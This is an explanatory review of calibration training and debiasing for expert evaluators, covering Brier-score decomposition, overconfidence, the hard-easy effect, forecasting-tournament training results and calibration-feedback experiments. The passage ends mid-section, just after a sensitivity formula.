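# Calibration training and consider-the-opposite debiasing for expert evaluators

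## What does it mean for an evaluator to be well calibrated?

Calibration is how closely people's confidence in their judgements matches how often those judgements are right. When a well-calibrated person gives claims a 70% chance of being true, about 70% of them are true. Psychologists have studied calibration for half a century, mostly with quiz questions and forecasts, and have usually found that people are overconfident. Calibration training is instruction and practice in stating probabilities, meant to correct this overconfidence. Debiasing is the wider term for any method of reducing a systematic error of judgement. One such method is to ask people to think of reasons they may be wrong.

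An expert evaluator uses knowledge of a field to decide whether a claim, argument or answer in it is correct. Journal referees, physicians giving second opinions and intelligence analysts weighing a source's report all do this work. Usually someone else has made the case and wants it accepted, and other people will act on the verdict. Misplaced confidence makes an evaluator stop checking too early, and it keeps the people who receive the verdict from telling a finding from a hunch. In 2002, for example, US intelligence estimates stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but a bipartisan commission later concluded that it had none.

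Expertise only partly protects against overconfidence. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that true experts are less likely than others to claim knowledge they do not have, while people who merely regard themselves as experts are more likely to. Research by Han and Dunning, described in Barksdale's *The Overconfidence Game*, suggests that experts are surer of what they know but no better at noticing what they don't. Calibration also depends heavily on feedback. Gruning and Krueger distinguish "kind" environments, where feedback is quick and accurate and confidence is a good sign of accuracy, from "wicked" ones, where feedback is late or noisy and confidence indicates little. People who judge arguments often work in wicked environments, where a referee, for example, may never learn whether a paper was right.

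### The Brier score and its parts

The usual measure of probability judgements is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. Let f be the probability an evaluator gives to a claim's being true, and let d be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Over N claims,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ [(f − d)² + ((1 − f) − (1 − d))²] = (1/N) Σ 2(f − d)²

The Brier score adds the squared error for "true" to the squared error for "false", so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). In an example from Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a forecaster calls an outcome 75% likely and it happens, which gives a score of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Some authors, including Kolassa in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, count the error only once, so their scores are half as large and run from 0 to 1.

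Evaluators get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an evaluator believes a claim is 70% likely, their expected score is 0.42 if they say 70%, 0.50 if they say 90% and 0.60 if they say 100%, where lower is better. This works because the score squares the errors. Kolassa points out that with absolute errors, the best policy would be to always say 0% or 100%.

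A single number hides two different abilities, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. Sort the claims into groups by the probability stated. Write fₖ for the probability stated in group k, nₖ for the number of claims in it, oₖ for the share of them that are true, and b for the share true among all N claims, the base rate. For yes/no claims,

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

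reliability = 2 Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = 2 Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)²

uncertainty = 2b(1 − b)

Despite its name, reliability is a penalty, and it is zero when every stated probability matches the share of true claims in its group. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest that "miscalibration" would be a better label. Resolution, which some authors call discrimination, measures how far the share of true claims in each group differs from the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the set of claims. It is the score an evaluator would get by stating the base rate every time.

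Suppose an evaluator judges 100 claims, half of them true. The evaluator gives 50 claims a 90% chance of being true, and 35 of them are. The other 50 get a 10% chance, and 15 of them are true. In the 90% group, each true claim adds 0.02 to the Brier total and each false one adds 1.62, for a total of 25. The 10% group also adds 25, so the Brier score is 50/100 = 0.50, the same as if the evaluator had said 50% for every claim. If the evaluator had instead said 70% and 30% for the same two groups, the score would have fallen to 0.42.

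| Answers | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 10%; 35 and 15 of 50 true | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 30%; 35 and 15 of 50 true | 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 90% and 10%; 45 and 5 of 50 true | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The evaluator who moved from 90% to 70% learned nothing about any claim. The upper group still holds the same 35 true claims and 15 false ones, and anyone who accepts whatever the evaluator thinks more likely than not will still be right 70 times in 100. So calibration and the Brier score can improve while the ability to tell true claims from false ones does not. The better calibration still helps a client who acts only on claims rated above 85%, since that client would have acted on 15 false claims under the overconfident ratings. But better sorting can add much more,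 as the last row shows, while the evaluator in the first row is perfectly calibrated and of no use.

If two forecasters have equal Brier scores on the same set of questions, one cannot be better than the other at both calibration and discrimination, as Merkle and Hartman note. The two terms tend to trade off, estimates of them from limited data are biased, and it is often hard to tell whether a difference is large. If a perfectly calibrated evaluator gives each of ten claims a 70% probability, there is more than a 90% chance that between five and nine of them will be true, so ten claims provide almost no information about calibration at that level.

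### Too sure of a verdict, or too narrow a range

For yes/no judgements, overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of judgements that turn out right. The evaluator in the example was 90% confident in each verdict (a 10% chance of "true" is a 90% chance of "false") and right 70% of the time, so their overconfidence was 20 points. In a classic 1977 experiment, people answered questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right. Their confidence systematically exceeded their accuracy.

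Questions with numerical answers reveal another fault. Researchers ask, for example, how long the Nile is, and request a lower and an upper bound that will contain the true value with 90% probability. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), report that such intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. They call this overprecision, meaning too much certainty about what one believes, and distinguish it from overestimation, which is thinking one has done better than one has. In a two-option question the two cannot be separated, because being too sure of having picked the right answer is both. In other tasks, people can show overprecision without overestimation, as when students are far too certain that they did badly on a test.

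People paid to state their uncertainty also show overprecision. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes an analysis of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American poll of economists. The forecasters were on average 53% confident but were right 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right about two-thirds of the time. By contrast, the New York Fed (2024) found that economic forecasters' stated uncertainty was on average in line with the size of their errors for horizons up to a year, but not for longer ones. Part of the difference may come from the measures used, since one analysis counts how often forecasts were right and the other compares stated uncertainty with the average size of the errors.

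### The hard-easy effect

Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions, shrinks as questions get easier, and often turns into underconfidence on very easy ones. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect. *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* found that participants were underconfident on easy items and overconfident on difficult ones. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* found the same pattern among nurses in a realistic clinical simulation. The nurses' resolution also got worse as the cases got harder, meaning that their confidence was less informative about which judgements were wrong.

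Part of the effect is arithmetic. Suppose accuracy drops from 80% on an easy set to 60% on a hard one, while average confidence drops only from 75% to 68%. The evaluator has gone from 5 points under to 8 points over. Whenever confidence follows difficulty less than point for point, a hard-easy effect must result. Moore and Healy explain why confidence should lag in this way. Someone who has just taken a quiz has only a rough impression of how it went, and sensibly combines it with what they expected beforehand:

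expected score = w × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − w) × (impression of the score)

where w lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the impression gets less trustworthy. With w at one half, a person who expected 5 out of 10 and really scored 2 will on average guess 3.5, and one who scored 8 will guess 6.5. The result looks like overconfidence in one case and excessive modesty in the other, although both people have reasoned properly. Overprecision behaves differently. Its size depends on how researchers put the question, but Moore and Healy found that these variations in method did not turn it into its opposite.

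The cause of the hard-easy effect is still disputed. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) lists possible causes that include cognitive mechanisms, experimenter bias, random error and statistical artifact. Whatever the cause, a course that tests people on hard questions at the start and easier ones at the end will seem to have cured their overconfidence.

People can be underconfident on one set of questions and overconfident on another that is about equally difficult. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* compares general-knowledge questions with short reasoning problems built so that a wrong answer springs to mind. For example, many people say that a runner who overtakes the person in second place is now in first, when the runner is in second. The same participants got 66% of the knowledge questions and 62% of the reasoning problems right,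 but they underestimated their score on the knowledge questions and overestimated it on the reasoning problems, believing they had solved 2.4 of the 3 when they had solved 1.9. People have some warning when they can't answer a question, but not when a wrong answer is attractive, so the second kind of question is more worrying for someone judging arguments.

Language models show the hard-easy effect too. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that the models were overconfident on average, especially on difficult tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones.

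### Overconfident people or overconfident moments?

Evidence is mixed on whether overconfidence is a general trait that an organisation could screen for with a quiz. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, tested 381 baseball fans on predicting games, solving pattern puzzles and guessing people's weights from photographs. Overestimation on one task hardly predicted overestimation on another (an average correlation of 0.12), and the same was true of overrating oneself relative to others (0.10). Overprecision correlated much more strongly across tasks (0.68). But different measures of certainty about a single estimate, including a rating scale, a bet and a 90% interval, correlated at only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.46 for simulated people with coherent beliefs and similar noise.

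Other teams see overconfidence as a trait. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, argue that performance interferes with measuring it. They flashed blurred images for a fraction of a second, so that people were in effect guessing and had no good basis for rating themselves highly. Those who did so anyway were also more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The two camps then agreed on a joint test with 942 Americans, reported in *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, using several tasks on which performance was ostensibly random. Confidence was consistent across the tasks, and both camps concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait". Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, go further and report a "core overconfidence" that is stable over time and common to all forms of overconfidence. Tymula (2025), in *Heritability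 of different measures of overconfidence*, studied 1,120 twins and estimated the heritability of overestimation at about 19%, with most of the variation coming from each person's own circumstances.

These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Where performance is random, differences in overconfidence are mostly differences in confidence, and people seem to bring a similar level of confidence to each task. Whether that level is too high depends on how much they know about the subject. A general quiz may identify people who are habitually confident, but it is a poor guide to how well calibrated a toxicologist is about toxicology.

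### Four families of remedies

Past research on debiasing falls into four families, according to what the method changes. Information-based methods teach people about errors such as overconfidence and leave them to correct those errors themselves. These methods cost the least but, according to the experimental evidence, also reduce bias the least, because people who recognise a bias in general may still miss it in their own judgements. Process-based methods give people a procedure to follow: consider the opposite, answer the same question twice, or start from the base rate in a class of similar cases.

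Feedback-based methods show people how their earlier judgements turned out so that they can adjust later ones. Several experiments have found that this improves both calibration and resolution, though people probably also need practice for the improvement to last. Feedback that lowers confidence would harm a group that is already underconfident, as some intelligence analysts have proved to be.

Format-based methods change how a problem is presented rather than training the person, for instance by giving frequencies ("30 out of 100") instead of percentages. They can also backfire. Hu and Simmons (2023) had people predict sports results or other participants' preferences, and asked some of them to assign probabilities to all the possible outcomes before saying how confident they were. Across ten studies, this usually made people more overconfident, apparently because filling in the distribution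 strengthened what they already believed. Earlier research had suggested the opposite, and Hu and Simmons had expected it too. Programmes often combine several families of methods. The short courses in the forecasting tournaments, for example, taught people about bias and gave them rules for using base rates, and participants then practised on scored questions for months.

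## How much does forecasting-tournament training improve accuracy?

The main evidence on short courses in probability judgement comes from a tournament in forecasting world events that ran from 2011 to 2015. Its sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Five university-based research groups entered, each with its own volunteers and methods. One, the Good Judgment Project, did so much better than the rest that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years.

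The project was also an experiment that randomly assigned people to training or no training, so a difference between the groups should come from the training and not from who chose to take it. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The first year began with 2,246 people, of whom 653 traded in prediction markets and 1,593 stated probabilities directly. The project recruited them through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Everyone needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, 83% were men, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. Those who answered enough questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of their accuracy.

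Each year the forecasters saw 100 to 150 questions that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental ballistic missile by a given date. They chose which ones to answer and could revise a forecast until the question closed. The project averaged each person's Brier score over the days they had an active forecast.

### From CHAMP to CHAMPS KNOW

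The first year had two rival online modules, each taking about 45 minutes and including comprehension questions. Forecasters could return to the material throughout the tournament. Scenario training resembled intelligence analysts' existing training. It taught people to imagine several futures, including the best and worst cases, to challenge their assumptions, and to check that the probabilities of all outcomes added up to 100%. Probability training used the acronym CHAMP, which stood for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging several estimates, mathematical models, and predictable biases such as overconfidence and base-rate neglect. It also explained the difference between calibration and resolution.

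Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, follow the course over all four years. In year 2 the project merged the two modules into one. In year 3, after observing the best forecasters, it rewrote CHAMP as CHAMPS KNOW. The H now stood for hunting for the right information, the A for adjusting forecasts when news arrives, and the P for post-mortems on scored forecasts. The new S stood for selecting questions on which forecasters had an advantage; in year 4 it became advice on how much effort each question deserved. KNOW was a short course in political science: knowing the power players and what they want, the norms and protocols of institutions, other perspectives, and wildcards. Each version was meant to take an hour at most.

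The probability training also included a small calibration exercise, a knowledge test in which people said how confident they were in each answer and then learned how accurate they had been (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*).

### A comparison class at work

A comparison class is a set of similar past cases, and a forecast should start from the base rate in that class. On 1 September 2011, the project asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. The training told people to ask how often this had happened in earlier four-month periods, and it had happened in about 20% of them. Without that step, someone who had been reading about naval disputes might have said 50%.

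If the true probability is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% can expect a Brier score of 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32, while one who says 50% will score 0.50 whatever happens. The forecast should then fall as time passes without an incident. If the daily risk is constant, the probability drops to about 11% at the halfway point and about 4% with three weeks to go. According to Mellers and colleagues, the project's best forecasters roughly followed this pattern, starting near 20% and drifting down.

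On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%, respectively, would have earned those scores. An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so one bad result does not count against the method. But the benefit of comparison classes appears only over many questions, and an evaluator who adopts them will sometimes look less accurate than a colleague who did not.

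### Four years of results

People chose which questions to answer, so someone who answered only easy ones could look skilled on raw Brier scores. Chang and colleagues therefore standardised each person's score on a question against the average score for that question. Zero is average, and negative is better. Their figures for people working alone follow.

| Year | Untrained people | Trained people | Standardised score, untrained | Standardised score, trained | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Gain |
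|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (probability) | 152 | 119 | +0.07 | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 (scenarios) | 152 | 113 | +0.07 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 194 | 205 | +0.05 | −0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 97 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year, though the evidence was weaker in years 3 and 4 (p = 0.021 and 0.028) than in years 1 and 2 (p < 0.001).

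The paper contains two errors. The abstract gives the gain as 6 to 11%, but the text and results table both give 12% for year 2, so the range should be 6 to 12%. The text for year 4 also gives the trained group a score of −0.01 and the untrained group −0.08, which would mean that training made forecasts less accurate. The table reverses both the scores and the group sizes. The table must be right, because the raw Brier scores also favour the trained group and the text then reports a 7% improvement.

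A gain of 6 to 12% is modest for any one person. Individual forecasters' standardised scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the gap between the groups was roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. If the scores were close to normally distributed, a randomly chosen trained forecaster would have beaten a randomly chosen untrained one 58 to 66% of the time. That improvement is well worth an hour of each participant's time. An organisation that makes thousands of judgements would notice it, though a client relying on a single trained evaluator probably would not.

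A month before the tournament's shorter yes/no questions closed, trained forecasters were also doing worse than they would have by relying on the base rate alone. Only about a fifth of those questions ended in a change from the status quo, so someone who gave every such change a 20% chance would have scored about 0.32. Untrained people working alone were averaging about 0.42 and trained people about 0.38. Nobody knew the base rate in advance, but the comparison suggests that people who had been told to use base rates were not using them nearly enough.

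### Which principles went with accuracy?

In year 4, the project asked trained forecasters to tick which of the ten CHAMPS KNOW principles they had used whenever they explained a forecast. They wrote 6,714 explanations and ticked at least one principle for 69% of them. Chang and colleagues matched the ticks to the forecasts' scores.

| Principle | Explanations citing it | Average score (lower is better) |
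|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Hunt for information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Adjust and update | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Mathematical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Post-mortems | 88 | 1.04 |
| Select questions or effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Norms and institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| No principle ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
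| Untrained forecasters | 6,622 | 0.49 |

In an analysis that included all ten principles, only comparison classes were significantly associated with better scores, while post-mortems and other perspectives were associated with worse ones. Chang and colleagues then excluded those two and compared the remaining probability principles, as a group, with the remaining political ones. Only the probability group was significantly associated with accuracy (p < 0.001, versus p = 0.78 for the political group).

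These correlations don't show that one could teach comparison classes and drop the other principles. Every trained forecaster had learned all ten principles and chose which to cite. Comparison classes are easiest to find for recurring events with a clear record, which may be easier to forecast by any method. People who look for a comparison class may also be better forecasters anyway. The result for post-mortems shows that a cited principle need not have caused the score, since people mostly write post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong. The analysis also treated the explanations as independent, though many came from the same people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

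Two other figures in the table make the course's effect harder to explain. Forecasts whose explanations had no principle ticked scored slightly better (0.37) than those with one or more ticked (0.42). Forecasters also cited comparison classes in fewer than one explanation in ten, so unless many people used them without ticking the box, comparison classes are unlikely to account for the whole effect.

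### Less confident and less erratic

Moore and colleagues examined calibration in 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. They measured confidence as the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely, and checked how often those outcomes occurred.

| Condition | Confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
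| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the effect did not fade over the forecasting year. But their overconfidence was low even without training, well below the 9-point average in a review that Moore and colleagues cite. In teams, the drop from 2.8 to 0.7 points was not statistically significant. In both settings, about two-thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and one-third from being right more often.

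Forecasters in all four conditions were still overconfident when they claimed certainty. Outcomes they gave a 100% chance, which made up 7.8% of forecasts, happened 84% of the time, less often than outcomes they gave a 95% chance, which happened 90% of the time. Most of the error came from 100% forecasts that were made early in a question's forecasting period and, as Mellers and colleagues note, not updated afterwards.

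Lower confidence, meaning forecasts closer to 50%, explains only part of the gain. Mellers and colleagues split the Brier scores into components and found that training improved both calibration and resolution in the first two years, so trained forecasters also got better at giving high probabilities to the things that happened. The statistical evidence was much stronger for resolution (p < 0.001 in both years) than for calibration (p = 0.04 and p < 0.05).

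Trained forecasters may have become more accurate without learning anything more about the world. Statistical modelling of the tournament data divides forecasters' errors into bias (putting the chance of change systematically too high or too low), lack of information, and noise (scatter unrelated to the outcome). For people working alone, a month before questions closed, training improved the Brier score by 6.2% through less noise and 0.8% through less bias, with no improvement from better information. Within teams, less noise improved the score by 10%. These results are surprising because the course was designed to remove biases. They also depend on the model, and some of the measured noise may be systematic error that the model does not represent.

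Noise in forecasts worsens the expected score even when it averages out. Suppose 70% is the right answer to many questions, but a forecaster says 50% on half of them and 90% on the other half, depending on her mood. Her average is still 70%, but her expected score worsens from 0.42 to 0.50. Noise also harms resolution, because it puts likely and unlikely events into the same probability group. A course that teaches people to start from a fixed point, such as a base rate, and to think about the difference between 90% and 95% could plausibly reduce this noise. This is fairly good news for evaluators, since a referee can become more consistent without knowing more.

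### Teamwork, practice and ability

The project varied several things besides training. Mellers and colleagues put some forecasters into online teams of up to 25 people (15 in year 2), who could share news, explain their forecasts and criticise one another's. In the second year, the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters, worked together in elite teams. Average Brier scores in year 2 on questions open for at least a month depended on when people made the forecast.

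| Condition in year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained people in teams did better than trained people working alone in all three periods. Training added little to a team's accuracy except in the middle weeks. The superforecasters did far better than anyone else, but the project had chosen them for their past results, and they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Their scores therefore reflect selection and effort as well as the benefit of working with other strong forecasters.

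In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) roughly estimate what contributed to the project's lead. Training, recruiting and keeping better forecasters, and using teams or prediction markets each contributed about 10%. Better statistical methods of combining many people's forecasts contributed 35%. The figures have different comparison groups, so they cannot simply be summed, but it is clear enough that the statistical methods contributed most. An organisation that could do only one of these things would gain more from combining several independent judgements well than from training one judge.

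The effect of practice is harder to assess. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Moore and colleagues found that people with experience from earlier tournament years did significantly better. People who made more forecasts on each question, which Chang and colleagues call targeted practice, were more accurate. Trained people made more of these forecasts than untrained people (1.58 per question against 1.35 in year 1, and 4.27 against 1.90 in year 3). Chang and colleagues found that this explained part of the training effect in years 1 and 3 but not in years 2 and 4, although they report three years out of four in their discussion. In years 1 and 3, it accounted for only about 0.02 of a roughly 0.1 difference in standardised scores. "Practice" may also be the wrong word, because someone who returns to a question has newer information, which alone improves a forecast.

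Cognitive ability predicted accuracy in all four years. Chang and colleagues measured it with tests of numeracy, spatial reasoning and the habit of checking an intuitive answer. People with higher scores did not generally gain more from the course; the only significant interaction between ability and training, for scenario training in year 1, suggested that they gained slightly less. Grit and open-minded thinking did not reliably predict accuracy. But in their 2015 study of the project's forecasters, Mellers and colleagues counted open-mindedness among the main predictors, along with political knowledge and time spent deliberating. Training, targeted practice, ability and motivation together explained only 10 to 20% of the variation in accuracy.

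### How far can the result be trusted?

Random assignment makes this much better evidence than most claims for training have. Good Judgment, the project's commercial successor, reports a larger gain: its workshop graduates were 33% more accurate than untrained people who joined its forecasting site at the same time (Good Judgment, 2023). But the company doesn't mention random assignment, and people who enrol in a workshop are probably keener than people who do not.

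The project's own comparison also has weaknesses. Its participants were educated volunteers who enjoyed forecasting, many of them enough to spend several hours a week on it for very little money. They weren't forecasting as part of their jobs, and most weren't experts on the subjects they forecast. Ordinary forecasters can start from a much lower level. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, collected sales forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms and found them remarkably inaccurate, with bias, predictable errors and overconfidence, especially in smaller firms. Such forecasters have more to gain from training than the volunteers did, but may be less inclined to apply it.

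Chang and colleagues also analysed only people who had forecast on more than 30 questions in a year. Excluding people after random assignment can bias the result if the treatment affects who is excluded, as it may have here. Mellers and colleagues found that trained forecasters attempted fewer questions than untrained ones in the first year. Conditions began that year with 177 people on average, and Chang and colleagues kept 152 untrained people but only 119 and 113 from the two trained groups. The trained forecasters who remained may have been unusually diligent. But Mellers and colleagues kept nearly everyone in their first-year analysis and still found a clear benefit, so the cut-off cannot have produced all of the benefit.

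Most returning forecasters stayed in the condition they had been in before, so the four years were not separate experiments. Later trained groups included many people who had already taken an earlier version of the course and had liked the tournament enough to return. Among first-time forecasters alone, the gains in years 2, 3 and 4 were 10%, 3% and 7%, and none was statistically significant (p = 0.07, 0.30 and 0.06). However, these groups were small, with 44 to 119 people each, and all three differences favoured training. A cautious estimate is that taking the course once improves a newcomer's accuracy by between 3 and 11%.

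*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein et al., 2024) presents the most serious challenge to these results. It reanalysed the tournament's first two years using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability from their answers to questions of varying difficulty. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, so their scores could also reflect those choices. When the model accounted for such factors, the benefits of training and teamwork shrank or disappeared, and in some cases the effects were negative.

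Timing could matter this much. In year 2, untrained people working alone scored 0.46 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.26 on those made in its last. That difference of 0.20 is several times the gain from training. Comparing people on the same question does not remove it, because the project scored people who joined a question late only on the later, easier days. Mellers and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in 2014, finding that training still predicted accuracy after they controlled for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates.

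Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that knowing which questions to take on, and when, is part of being a good forecaster. This is a fair reply for analysts who choose their own questions, but it is less convincing for evaluators who must judge an assigned manuscript or case file by a deadline, because they cannot use the course's advice on selecting questions. Mellers has proposed a joint experiment with Hauenstein's team in which everyone answers the same questions during the same period. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton School, lists it as a funded proposal. Its result would be more useful for judging arguments than another tournament in which forecasters choose what to answer and when.

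Even if the gain is real, nobody knows which part of the course produced it. The project's aim was to win, so the course combined every promising technique, and the control group had no substitute activity to match the extra hour of attention. In year 1, the scenario module, which took a very different approach, did as well as the probability module among the people Chang and colleagues analysed. In the larger sample of Mellers and colleagues, it did somewhat worse than the probability module but still better than no training. Moore and colleagues report that scenario training had no effect on overconfidence. It seems that an hour spent thinking about uncertainty in almost any organised way improves forecasts a little, but that reducing confidence requires explicit warnings about overconfidence.

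A few experiments have tested individual parts of the training. The Monkey Cage's *Experimental Analysis* (2012) describes one in which 308 people predicted movements in the Dow Jones index and other figures. A third learned how often changes of various sizes had occurred in the previous year, a third learned how far off their own predictions had been the week before, and the rest learned neither. Both kinds of information improved accuracy by about 10 to 15%. That is at least as much as the whole tournament course achieved, but the experimenter gave people the base rate, while the course could only tell them to find one. Feedback alone has had less consistent results. Martin and Mandel (2025) found no benefit from either of the two training regimes they tried in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*.

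## Does feedback on calibration improve judgement or only lower confidence?

The tournament course combined a little feedback with much else, so it can't show what feedback does alone. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1950s with a simple exercise. A person answers a batch of questions and states their confidence in each answer, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. The trainer groups the answers by stated confidence and works out the share right in each group. The person compares that share with their stated confidence and adjusts on the next batch. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone who is right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% confident. That person could say 65% whenever the feeling returns, which improves calibration but not resolution.

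Calibration training can also improve scores just by teaching people to state lower confidence, because most people are overconfident on most test questions. This looks the same as better self-monitoring until the questions get easier or the person is underconfident to begin with. In those cases, someone who had become better at sensing when they were right would raise their confidence, while someone who had only learned to lower it would score worse.

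### How the Hubbard course works

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes Calibrated Probability Assessments, an online course sold by the consulting firm Hubbard Decision Research. The course has six video modules and takes three to four hours. Trainees take six tests, with 100 true/false questions and 100 interval estimates in all. After each test, they see the right answers and how their confidence compared with their results.

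The first of the course's two techniques, the equivalent-bet test, helps people put a number on how sure they feel. Suppose a trainee says she is 80% sure that Mars is farther from Earth than Venus is. She can bet on her answer and win $1,000 if she is right, or spin a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. If she would rather spin the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her figure. If she would rather bet on her answer, she should raise it. She repeats the choice with the wheel set to her new figure until she has no preference.

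For a 90% interval, trainees test each bound separately against a wheel that wins 95% of the time. Someone who thinks Toronto has at most 5 million people chooses between betting on that and spinning the wheel, and raises the bound if she prefers the wheel. According to the course, most people prefer the wheel at first but then don't widen their ranges enough, so it teaches them to start with extremely wide ranges and narrow them.

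The other technique is the premortem, which comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. Trainees make an estimate, assume it is wrong, explain why it might be, and revise it. A trainee who realises she knows little about Toronto would widen her range.

The bet can show people that they have stated more confidence than they feel, but not that the feeling itself is mistaken. For example, someone who sincerely believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will happily bet on it. The premortem might expose the mistake because people have to look for reasons, but they look only for reasons to be less sure.

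### What one round of feedback teaches

A referee who has judged whether the main results of 200 papers would replicate could get three kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback shows her that a particular result did not replicate. Performance feedback shows her that she was right about 70% of the papers on which she was 90% confident. Feedback about the subject matter, which psychologists call environmental feedback, shows her what the papers that replicate have in common. Only environmental feedback directly gives her a better way to tell sound papers from unsound ones.

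*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the best-known experiments on performance feedback. In the first, people answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session they received a graph of their calibration, their Brier score and a measure of their overconfidence, and discussed the results with a trainer for 5 to 10 minutes. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The other 2,000 questions in the first experiment added little, so people had probably learned a single correction rather than a skill that improves with practice.

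In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), the same psychologists brought back 15 of their trainees between three months and a year after the training. The trainees answered 500 questions about which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther away, or which of two events happened first. Twelve untrained people took the same test, as did eight people who had worked on calibration research, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves.

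| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Share right | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Overconfidence (minus means underconfidence) | 5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal is 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had the best calibration, and its members were much more careful about claiming certainty. The last row is less encouraging. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had divided the questions into an easy half and a hard half, using the ratio between the two populations, distances or ages. They then calculated

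sensitivity = (average confidence on easy questions − average confidence on hard ones) / (share right on easy questions − share right on hard ones)

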